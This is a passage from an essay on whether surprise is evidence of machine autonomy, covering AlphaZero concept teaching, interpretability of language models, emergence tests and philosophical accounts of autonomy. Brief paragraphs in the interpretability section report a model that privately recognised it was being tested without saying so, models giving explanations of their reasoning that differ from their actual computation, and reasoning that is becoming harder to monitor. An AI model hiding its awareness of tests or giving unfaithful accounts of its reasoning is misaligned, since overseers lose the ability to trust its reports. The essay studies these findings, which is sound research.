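Chess players have more reason to want an explanation, since they can use it in their own games. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became stronger than any person at chess by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not yet have, and to teach them to four of the world's best players.

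AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The network turns each position along these lines into a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layer that the researchers mainly used. They looked for a set of weights, with as many as possible equal to zero, that would give a higher weighted sum at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected ones. Suppose that one of the numbers rose whenever White's pieces had more room, and AlphaZero preferred a line because it gained room. A weight on that number alone would then separate the lines. Schut and colleagues treat such a set of weights as a *concept*. (If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the preferred line has the lower sum.)

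There is some evidence that concepts found in this way affect play. Pushing the network's activations toward a concept that chess players already had a name for helped it solve more puzzles on that theme.

Most of the concepts the researchers found in AlphaZero's own play were no use for teaching. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and dropped any concept that the human games could account for just as well. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original set.

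Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
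| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, one of them by only a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the old ones, and no comparison group solved them without having seen AlphaZero's lines. The scores may also understate what was learned, since the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

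The comments are more persuasive than the scores. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses without that weakness. After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what it achieved. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

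The teaching did not work for another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching, but in a later puzzle rejected the right move because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn or piece. Schut and colleagues suggest that the rules human players learn, such as bringing the king to safety early, affect which ideas they consider at all.

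Fan Hui could explain why AlphaGo's move 37 was good, but not why the program had chosen it. Schut and colleagues came closer to explaining a program's choices, because they derived concepts from the internal numbers of AlphaZero's network and from the lines its search preferred. The grandmasters, however, saw only positions and moves, so they may have learned a good chess idea that differs somewhat from the one in the network. And because the researchers had kept only the concepts that a weaker network could learn, little can be inferred from their success about how much of AlphaZero's skill people could ever understand.

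### Tracing an answer through a language model

Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to explain individual outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Because a single neuron in such a model often seems to do several unrelated jobs, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million *features*. A feature is usually inactive, and when it is active it often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city.

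They then gave the model a sentence to complete and calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word. They dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the main steps, which they call an *attribution graph*. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

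In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that the state was Texas and then found its capital. The graph contained both a shortcut and the two-step route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, as expected if it was using the two-step route.

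The method can also correct researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose each rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. For a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", they found that features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in a sample of 25 other poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70 percent of cases. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan.

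Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which they had chosen themselves and which were mostly short. Even in the successful cases, they say, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One gap is that the graphs don't explain the model's *attention*, which determines what information moves from earlier words to later ones. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step worked by changing attention, so the graph could not show it.

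### Whether models can explain themselves

Asking a model how it got its answer is much easier than reconstructing its computation, but its explanation can differ from what researchers find inside it. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with 36 + 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

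Their explanation is that the model acquired the two abilities separately. It learned to describe addition from text in which people explain how they add, and it developed its own way of adding because that way gave right answers during training. If so, a model's description of its method may be plausible even when it has no connection with the method. A grower who asked such a model why it filled the tanks at noon could get a textbook paragraph that correctly explains how water tanks store heat but might not give the model's actual reason for filling them.

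Models' reports about themselves can be informative. An October 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a collection of the company's interpretability research, found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. A model could have this ability and still make the mistake about addition, just as people can report that they are in pain without knowing how they recognise a face. But someone who wants to rely on a particular report needs independent evidence that it is accurate.

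A model's output may also leave something out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another copy to recover the activity from the description alone. The more accurately the second copy recovers the activity, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

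The written reasoning that OpenAI released with its proof about entangled games likewise left out what Henry Yuen most wanted explained.

### Whether better tools are closing the gap

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help make AI safe immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

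One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newest models' solutions are therefore becoming harder to reconstruct from what the models write.

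Tools for inspecting the inside of a model are also improving. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced a "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Within months, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* a version that identifies the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably, mainly because it discards noisy data that had degraded the original.

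Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic than either laboratory. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he estimates that only 2 to 4 percent of the neurons in a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, are not yet understood. About 90 percent have one main job, and most of the rest have two related ones.

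The two figures come from different models and use different standards, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, so they don't measure progress precisely. Some of the progress also came from changes to the networks rather than from better tools. When Cammarata retrained an old image-recognition network with improvements that engineers had introduced for other reasons, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to nearly all. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) doubts whether anyone can tell if Goodfire's methods work on the leading companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the methods to carry over. Even someone who knows what every neuron does still has to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one particular answer, just as Thompson knew the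 setting of every cell in his circuit but still had to work out how the cells worked together.

Researchers seem able to reconstruct any given machine's solutions only in part, but they will probably reconstruct more over time. None of these researchers has shown that a solution has no intelligible explanation, and several have explained things that were obscure a few years earlier. But companies keep building new machines, and the tools for explaining them may always lag behind the latest one. The proportion of AI solutions that nobody can explain could therefore stay the same, or even rise, while each solution becomes easier to explain.

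This is a problem for a criterion that counts a machine as autonomous because its designers cannot explain what it did. Under that criterion, Claude 3.5 Haiku, like the grower's program, would no longer get credit for an answer once somebody traced how it was produced. If the criterion instead requires that no intelligible explanation exists, the remaining failures to find one become weaker evidence each time researchers explain something that had seemed impenetrable.

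Reconstructing a machine's solution can be better evidence that the solution came from the machine than failing to reconstruct it. If nobody can see how a network reached an answer, the network might have memorised it from a person's text. By tracing the answer about Austin, Lindsey and colleagues showed that the model had also worked it out in two steps. Schut and colleagues kept only chess concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than human games did, which is a reason to think that nobody had supplied them. Thompson found that his circuit depended on cells with no connection to its output, an arrangement no engineer would have designed. In each case, the researchers had to explain part of the solution to learn about its origin.

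## Objections to treating surprise as evidence of autonomy

Surprise has many causes besides autonomy, and some autonomous agents don't surprise anyone. It is still more convenient evidence than a reconstruction of how a network reached its solution, because people notice surprise long before anyone has completed the reconstruction.

### Surprise depends on the observer

Many of a grandmaster's moves surprise a beginner but not another grandmaster. The moves and the player who made them are the same in both cases, so the surprise must depend partly on the observer.

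Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, made the observer part of a test. They worked on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, and they wanted their colleagues to stop calling every unexpected result "emergent". Under their *emergence test*, a system shows emergent behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language.
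2. **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in a different language.
3. **Surprise.** The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

One system that passes is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white cells. At each step the ant moves forward one cell. If the new cell is white, the ant paints it black and turns right, and if it is black, the ant paints it white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of steps the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. This surprised Ronald and his co-authors even though they knew the rules, which contain nothing about highways.

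A wall-following robot fails the test. Its program only makes it seek walls and avoid obstacles. The AI researcher Luc Steels called the wall-following emergent because the robot never senses whether it is keeping a constant distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagree, since anyone who knows about the two simpler behaviours can easily work out that the robot will follow walls.

The most awkward case for Ronald and colleagues is a flock of simulated birds from 1987. Each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their average heading, and move towards their average position. The flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and joins up again on the other side. The researchers say this was a clear case of emergence in 1987, but that the same program may no longer be one because computer animators have used the method so widely that it surprises nobody.

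However, surprise can fade without anyone understanding the system better. People who have seen many such flocks in films expect them, but most could not work out from the three rules that a flock would form. Surprise can also persist even when people expected the system to work. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. It picks up 72 percent of the items in tests, but the engineer can't explain its strange routes in terms of its sensors and motors, so he is amazed every time he thinks hard about them. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" because he had expected the robot to work somehow.

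The best reply to the objection is to specify the observer. The epistemic-limitation condition does this by naming the creator or anyone with the creator's resources. A beginner's surprise then doesn't count, and it doesn't matter if the surprise fades, because later films cannot change what a programmer was able to foresee in 1987. Ronald and colleagues also suggest that researchers who think of emergence as a departure from the observer's expectations should write those expectations down before the experiment.

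This reply oddly implies that the same flocking program would satisfy the condition in 1987 but fail it now, because anyone who types it in today knows what it will do. That would be absurd for a measure of the program's sophistication, but it is more reasonable for minimal autonomy. Minimal autonomy is independence from the designers, so whether a program has it depends partly on them, and today's programmer produces the flock on purpose. The objection therefore defeats any appeal to surprise in general, but not an appeal to what particular designers could have foreseen.

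### Dice, storms and random text

Storms and dice surprise people, but nobody thinks they are autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the examples of a unique, intricate snowflake and a new pattern of desert dunes. Both are new and beautiful, but no agent made them, so many philosophers deny that they are creative. The program Langton's ant is a similar case. It passes the emergence test, but it has no goal of building a highway or anything else.

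The standard measure of the simplest kind of surprise is *surprisal*, which is −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a six on a fair die has about 2.6 bits. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three senses in which an idea can be surprising. She illustrates the statistical sense with a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby, which has a surprisal of about 6.7 bits if the odds reflect the horse's real chances.

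By this measure, noise is very surprising. Suppose a program prints 1,000 characters, choosing each at random from 26 letters and a space. Every possible output has a probability of 1 in 27^1000, which gives a surprisal of about 4,755 bits. AlphaGo's policy network estimated the probability of move 37 at one in ten thousand, which gives only 13.3 bits, less than any sequence of 14 coin tosses.

*Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021) describes another measure that machine-learning researchers use. *Bayesian surprise* is the amount by which an observation changes someone's beliefs about how things work. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a coin has two heads, and otherwise takes it to be fair. If it lands heads ten times in a row, he should raise the 1 percent to 91 percent. If he instead sees a particular mixed sequence of ten heads and tails,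 he should lower it to zero, a change of only one percentage point. Yet the mixed sequence has the higher surprisal, 10 bits against 6.5, because a two-headed coin could also have produced the run of heads.

Bayesian surprise therefore filters out most noise, but not mistakes. If the grower discovered that her program had been confusing Celsius with Fahrenheit, she would greatly change her beliefs about the program, but the error would not be a sign of autonomy.

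One answer is that the argument for machine autonomy starts from innovations, which have to work, and random output rarely does. This excludes nearly all random output, but not lucky accidents. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over paints in a studio, and the spill happens to form a beautiful and original picture on a canvas. Gaut says this person was not creative, because the picture was purely a matter of luck.

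Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, agree, but think the person lacked an ability. On their account, people who call someone creative infer that he or she is organised in a way that could produce new and valuable things again, and not at random. A monkey that occasionally types a good poem has no such ability. Evidence of the ability includes repeated success, variation that is neither random nor mere repetition, and adjustment to obstacles.

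The grower could look for this evidence in her own program by removing the tanks from the simulation and adding a thick stone floor and some blinds. If the program then found a way to save fuel by opening the blinds at midday to let the sun warm the floor, that would suggest it had not picked the noon filling at random, because a program that had done so would probably now print something useless.

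Surprise alone is therefore not sufficient evidence of autonomy, but designers can check whether a particular surprise was an accident by testing whether the machine succeeds repeatedly and adjusts to obstacles. Passing this test doesn't establish that the machine is an agent. Evolution would pass it too, as Pearson and colleagues point out, and most people would hesitate to call evolution an agent.

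### Predictable people

A predictable action can still be autonomous. The treasurer of a village club has kept honest accounts for thirty years. If a builder offers her money to approve a false invoice, everyone who knows her could predict that she would refuse. The refusal is still her own, because she has thought about honesty and can explain why it matters to her. A treasurer who tossed a coin to decide would be less autonomous, even though her choice would be harder to predict.

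Originality can be unsurprising too. Delacroix gives the example of a friend whose original theorem comes as no surprise. One could answer that people expected the friend to prove something but didn't foresee the theorem itself, just as Yudkowsky expected Kasparov to win without foreseeing his moves. That answer doesn't apply to the treasurer, because her neighbours foresaw exactly what she would do.

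Her case is a problem for any view that requires unpredictability, as Abramson's condition does for thinking. The most promising defence is that her neighbours predict her from her record, not from knowledge of how anyone designed her. Turing's ignorant teacher could sometimes predict the pupil from past behaviour too. The condition could allow predictions from experience and exclude only those that a designer could make from the design.

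Suppose a treasurer is honest because her parents set out to raise an honest child and succeeded exactly as planned. If she were a machine, Turing might have called this cheating. Yet few people would conclude that her honesty belonged to her parents rather than to her. If a machine could have principles of its own, it could presumably act on them just as its designers had foreseen.

Surprise is therefore not necessary for autonomy. It might still be evidence of autonomy, just as a cough is evidence of a cold even though many people with colds don't cough. But the evidence is weaker if many autonomous agents are like the treasurer.

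### Surprising people and originating something

Delacroix argues that Turing was wrong to substitute surprise for origination, because each can occur without the other. A rainbow can surprise people without being original, and an unrecognised artist can challenge accepted norms without surprising anyone.

Delacroix separates surprises in two ways. A *trivial* surprise is only a failed prediction, such as Turing's surprise at his voltages, while a *non-trivial* one leads people to question their understanding of themselves or of something around them. A surprise is *co-produced* if it comes partly from someone's effort to be original, not only from the audience's interpretation. A rainbow may cause a non-trivial surprise, but the surprise is not co-produced because the rainbow makes no such effort. According to Delacroix, only surprises that are both non-trivial and co-produced are meaningfully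 connected to Lovelace's claim.

Delacroix applies this to a program that predicts how atoms can arrange themselves in crystals. Its results might lead scientists to revise their hypotheses about a crystal's properties, which would be a non-trivial surprise. But the program only works out what the equations of quantum mechanics allow and does not attempt to be original. Delacroix judges move 37 the same way, and attributes the originality to the Go experts who saw its significance rather than to the move itself.

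This overstates the experts' contribution. They needed great skill to understand the move, but it was already strong before they did, and AlphaGo had chosen it because the move did well in its simulations.

Delacroix's conclusion depends on a demanding idea of what trying to be original involves. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Delacroix holds that people who originate something must interpret shared expectations well enough to challenge those expectations and still be understood. What they produce must also lead to something further, such as a new practice. AlphaGo has only *operational* autonomy, like a pupil who has mastered long division. *Creative* autonomy is the ability to question and change the rules, and Delacroix thinks even this is not enough for originality without the ability to interpret other people.

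The account suits artists and political reformers better than mathematicians. If a recluse proved the Riemann hypothesis and left the proof in a drawer, with no thought of readers, it would be strange to deny that she originated the proof.

Delacroix ends by reversing Turing's question and asking whether people can surprise computers in a non-trivial, co-produced way. Machine-learning researchers already work on a limited version of this problem. As some learning programs accumulate data, the uncertainty in their models of the world shrinks almost to zero and they stop detecting changes, so researchers deliberately preserve a little uncertainty. Delacroix considers this technique useful but thinks it misses the most important surprises.

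The grower's vent program shows the difference. Suppose she replaces her plants with mushrooms, which like cool, damp air. She sets a new target temperature, and the program adjusts its parameters every evening until it gets close. It has corrected its predictions, but it has no way of working out that the greenhouse now has a different purpose.

*Taking Turing by surprise?* (Delacroix, 2018) gives a further reason to doubt that computers can be surprised as people are, by linking deep surprise to habit. People find it hard to break habits and feel the effort in their bodies, as when they give up smoking. Computers store and reuse repeated calculations but can discard them without that struggle. This is a good reason to think that a computer's surprise would differ from a person's, but it doesn't show that a computer could never revise its whole picture of a situation because of something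 a person did.

One advantage of the reversed question is that its answer depends on the machine and not on its audience. The question also has some support from theories of human creativity that focus on the creator's own lack of foresight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that creators cannot fully foresee their own creative ideas, since someone who foresaw the result at the start would need no further process to reach it. But a machine that people could deeply surprise might still get a particular solution from its training data, so the answer wouldn't show where that solution came from.

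Zeng (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on surprise. In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng argues that novel output is not enough for creativity, since even a random system can produce it. Zeng's ten requirements for a creative machine include identifying for itself what is wrong with a situation, observing the consequences of its response, and revising its view of what matters. The grower's program could not do the first or the last of these, because she chose the problem and it had no way to reconsider her choice. However, Zeng allows that a system may act autonomously without being creative, so failing these requirements doesn't rule out autonomy.

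Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, accept that agents built on language models already produce new, surprising and valuable results, but find the process behind those results lacking. They argue that the agents work only on problems that come from outside, keep the same underlying model whatever happens to them, and have no intentions. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, argues that creativity also requires curiosity, which current AI lacks.

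Pearson and colleagues offer the best reply to arguments of this type. They treat intention as good evidence of creative ability, but not as part of it. They would still call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces but could say nothing about its intentions. They apply the same reasoning to Emily Brontë, who published only one novel. She planned *Wuthering Heights* carefully and solved many smaller problems while writing it, so readers can infer that she could have written another novel. Her intentions matter because they help show that the book was no accident, and people could find other ways to show the same about a machine's work.

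The objection to Turing's substitution of surprise for origination is right, because the two are clearly different. But Delacroix and Brainard ask what full originality or creativity requires. Minimal autonomy requires less, and a machine might have it without curiosity or any wish to be understood. The next section discusses what it does require.

### The Lovelace effect

Pearson and colleagues base part of their case on how people talk. They found that use of the phrase "creative AI" rose sharply in English-language books from about 2017, although they admit that some writers may have been denying that it exists. Even sincere praise may depend more on the audience than on the machine. *The Lovelace Effect* uses that name for situations in which people perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative, and argues that the setting can do much to produce this perception.

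Its main example is a 2019 exhibition at a gallery in Chelsea, the centre of New York's art trade. The pictures came from AICAN, a system that the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal and his collaborators built at Rutgers University. Elgammal trained it on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. One network generated pictures and another evaluated them, a design that was meant to help the system learn the style of the tradition without imitating it too closely.

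The organisers hung the pictures individually, several in wooden frames, with titles such as "Faceless Portrait of a Merchant". The publicity named AICAN and Elgammal as collaborators, and a written statement mentioned the algorithm's "imagination". Prints sold for between $6,000 and $18,000. Elgammal said that people were slower to see AICAN's pictures as art when he showed them at technology events.

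This is suggestive, but it is a study of one exhibition, not an experiment. Visitors to a gallery and visitors to a technology fair differ in many ways besides what they are shown. Showing the same pictures to randomly chosen groups, with and without the frames, titles and statement, would be more informative.

Audiences may give a machine too much credit, but they can also be biased against machines and give them too little. *The Lovelace Effect* cites research in which people resisted the idea that computers make art, and Pearson and colleagues describe a 2022 survey in which people rated artificial agents as much less creative than humans.

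The staging of the AlphaGo match may also have encouraged spectators to think of the program as a player, because a person sat opposite Lee Sedol and placed the program's stones on the board. The staging did not affect whether professionals had expected move 37 or whether the move was good.

The best reply to this objection distinguishes admiration from failed prediction. Cully's team had assumed that their six-legged robot could not walk without foot contact, and that assumption was wrong however the result was presented. Similarly, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who announces it. But designers are an audience too, and they often have something to gain. A company that sells a model benefits when people believe that it astonished its makers, so the makers' recollections of being surprised are weaker evidence than predictions they wrote down beforehand. The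 objection seriously weakens the testimony of impressed spectators, but it weakens the evidence from a recorded prediction that failed much less.

### How much a surprise should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Under this rule, how strongly surprise supports autonomy depends on how much more often autonomous machines surprise their designers than other machines do. Nobody knows the true rates, so the figures here are only illustrative.

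Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.10 probability that a certain machine has minimal autonomy. She also thinks that it would surprise its designers with probability 0.90 if it were autonomous, and with probability 0.80 if it were not, because noise, mistakes and ignorance are so common. Then the machine surprises them. The new probability that it is autonomous is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 0.11.

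Out of 1,000 such machines, 100 would be autonomous, and 90 of these would surprise their designers. But so would 720 of the 900 that are not autonomous. Only one in nine of the surprising machines would therefore be autonomous, hardly more than the one in ten she started with.

Now suppose that the designers count a surprise only if it remains after controlling for noise, error and ignorance, and that this lowers a non-autonomous machine's probability of producing one from 0.80 to 0.20. The number of non-autonomous machines that produce a surprise falls from 720 to 180, and the probability that a machine that produces one is autonomous rises to 90/270, or about 0.33. A surprise is now useful evidence of autonomy, but the machine is still twice as likely to be non-autonomous as autonomous.

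The designers could control for noise by running the system again with different random choices, and then on altered versions of the problem, as with the stone floor. They could control for error by trying the solution outside the simulation, where box surfing would fail. For a proof, they could have Lean check the steps and ask specialists whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

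Ignorance is harder to control for. Before the run, the designers should record what they expect and which kinds of solution they have considered. They could then give a second team the same program, tools and time, and ask it to find the same solution, or one of the same kind, without seeing the machine's answer. The designers should also search the training data and the instructions people gave the system, since a solution that is new to the designers may be familiar to someone else, as the CRISPR-like enzymes were to the Copenhagen team.

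The 0.90 may also be too high. If many autonomous agents are as predictable as the treasurer, the figure might be nearer 0.50. With the controls in place, a surprise would then raise the probability of autonomy from 0.10 to only about 0.22. The controls might also discard some real cases, such as an autonomous machine that found a brilliant solution once and never repeated it.

A second surprise from the same machine usually adds less evidence of autonomy than the first. If two surprises were independent and both remained after the controls, the original figures would give a probability of about 0.69. But the same gap in the designers' knowledge can produce many surprises, as it did with Krcah's jumping creatures. A new surprise adds more evidence if it comes from a different kind of problem, or if other designers also failed to foresee it.

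The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.50 would reach about 0.82 after one surprise that passed the controls, but a person certain that nothing designed can be autonomous starts at zero and stays there no matter how many surprises the machine produces.

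## What a minimal notion of machine autonomy requires

Surprise can be evidence of autonomy only if the two are different things. Most definitions of autonomy concern how a machine produces its behaviour and how much of that behaviour somebody else controls, and don't mention what anybody expected.

### Autonomous from whom

Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, treats autonomy as a relation between two agents. X is autonomous from Y to the degree that X pursues its goals without input from Y. A machine can therefore be autonomous from its user but not from its maker. It can also be autonomous in only one respect, such as navigation. Minimal autonomy fits this account if X is the machine, Y is its designer, and the autonomy concerns only a particular solution.

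Müller adds that X and Y must both be agents. Being able to live only in one particular cave does not make an animal less autonomous, because the cave is not an agent.

It is harder to say what counts as input. A designer's program is itself an input that the machine receives once, at the start. If the program counts, no machine is autonomous from its designer. If it doesn't, a machine that follows a script becomes completely autonomous as soon as the designer stops intervening. Müller's extreme example of a script is a table that pairs every possible state of the surroundings with an action. He points out that even a scripted machine can surprise its makers if the script is complicated enough. A definition of autonomy therefore needs some way other than surprise to tell how much of the behaviour the designer scripted.

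### Boden's three dimensions

*Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) starts from two conflicting intuitions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, explained an ant's erratic path as a series of simple reactions to obstacles. Since the ground determines the path, the ant seems to have little autonomy. But by the early 1990s some engineers were building insect-like robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and they called these robots autonomous for that reason. They thought a robot lacked autonomy if it carried out a programmer's detailed plan.

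Boden reconciles the two intuitions by separating three aspects of control, each of which has degrees:

- **History:** how far behaviour depends on inner mechanisms that the agent's past has shaped, and not only on what is around it now.
- **Self-generation:** how far those mechanisms arose within the agent, instead of somebody imposing them from outside.
- **Reflection:** how far the agent can think about its own mechanisms and selectively change them.

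The ant in Simon's description scores low on history, and the robot with the programmer's plan scores low on self-generation. The grower's vent program has some history, because past weather has shaped its parameters, but it has no capacity for reflection.

Boden discusses unforeseen behaviour under self-generation, where she contrasts behaviour that emerges from a system's own organisation with behaviour that a designer planned. One of her examples is the simulated flock of birds, whose three rules don't mention a flock. Another comes from researchers who evolved simulated robots with both whiskers and eyes. When a task didn't require whiskers, the links between the whiskers and the robot's control network could disappear, and the eyes could take over the spare parts of the network. If the task was simple enough, one of the eyes might lose its links too.

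Boden says that programmers *often* don't foresee such behaviour, so she doesn't make surprise part of the definition. Her contrast also doesn't separate whether the designers prefigured a behaviour from whether it emerges from lower-level rules. Today's animators have a flock in mind when they type in rules about individual birds, so they have prefigured the flock even though it emerges from those rules. Only the prefiguring matters for independence from the designers.

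Reflection is the hardest of the three for machines. Boden accepts, for the sake of argument, the common belief that conscious deliberation is the crux of human autonomy. Evolutionary programs change their own rules by mutation and selection, without considering whether a change is a good idea. In 1993 she thought the most helpful models of deliberation were old-fashioned AI programs that planned at several levels.

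Boden doesn't include unpredictability in her list. She discusses it only to rebut the common assumption that a deterministic machine must be predictable and therefore can't be autonomous. She argues that deterministic processes can be unpredictable, and that people sometimes can't tell what they will choose until they choose it.

Being hard to explain also doesn't make a machine more autonomous on Boden's dimensions. Karl Sims, whose creatures fell over instead of walking, also wrote a program that bred pictures. A person picked one or two pictures from a screen of twenty, and the program mutated or combined the formulas behind them to make the next screen. Sims could read the formula for any picture but often couldn't say why it produced that picture. Boden calls this unintelligible emergence. She calls the flock intelligible emergence, because anyone who knows the three rules can see how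 they produce it. The Lovelace Test, by contrast, would treat the two very differently.

### Wheeler on control over oneself

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, builds on Boden's analysis and defines machine autonomy as control over oneself or over some part of one's activity. Being in control doesn't require controlling every cause. A skilled footballer cannot control the wind but can allow for it, and even use it to score from a free kick. Wheeler also notes that one agent can sometimes steer another by arranging its circumstances without taking away its autonomy. A greengrocer who halves the price of plums knows that more customers will buy them, but the customers still decide for themselves. This supports the verdict on the honest treasurer, whose neighbours could foresee her refusal.

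Randomness usually reduces control. Tennis players who spin a racquet to decide who serves first give up control of that decision. Wheeler allows that giving up control can be a rational choice, and so an exercise of autonomy. But the players exercise their autonomy by choosing to spin the racquet, which anybody could predict, rather than through the unpredictable way it lands.

The emphasis on control also fills a gap in Boden's account. Wheeler describes a neural network that had learned to recognise pictures of cars. Researchers changed a few pixels too slightly for people to notice, and the network no longer classified the pictures as cars. The failures weren't random, since the researchers could generate them systematically, and they came from a mechanism that the network had learned rather than one written by a person. The network therefore does fairly well on history and self-generation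 even when it makes a ridiculous mistake, but it lacks reliable control over its task.

Wheeler pictures Boden's dimensions as the three axes of a space, with more autonomous agents further out. He thinks the dimensions still fall short of full autonomy. For a machine to be autonomous in the way people fear when they imagine a superintelligence with goals of its own, he says, it would have to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. Boden's dimensions suggest this but don't require it. A chess program that learned from its own games, and could inspect and rewrite its own methods, would be far out on all three axes but might still never aim at anything except winning at chess.

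Wheeler says that explaining what would make a life-plan the machine's own probably requires a theory of the self, and perhaps of consciousness. He suggests the easier question of whether a machine could use evidence to add new beliefs, desires and values to the set that governs its behaviour. Some researchers think the brain does this by a form of Bayesian inference, a technique long used in AI. The suggestion works better for beliefs than for values, because a machine could learn from evidence that the greenhouse is cold, but it is less clear what evidence would lead it to care about orchids.

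Minimal autonomy does not require a life-plan. A mathematician may work only on problems her employer chooses and have no long-term plans, but she is still the source of her proofs. Wheeler also recognises a milder form of autonomy, which machines such as self-driving cars have when people hand over control of an activity to them. This form is too weak, because it would include thermostats, to which people hand over control of their heating.

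### Seth's measure of self-determination

*Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) introduces *G-autonomy*, a numerical measure of one part of self-control. The G refers to Clive Granger, who introduced the underlying statistical method in 1969. By this measure, a system determines itself to the extent that its own past helps to predict its future better than its surroundings alone would.

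Vančo (2012), in *Quantification of causal interactions in complex systems*, writes out the calculation. Let X be the variable of interest and Z the external variables. Someone first predicts each value of X from the past values of Z alone, and then predicts it again from the past values of both Z and X. The variance of the errors, which is roughly their average squared size, shows how good each set of predictions is. The G-autonomy of X is

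ln (error variance without X's own past / error variance with X's own past).

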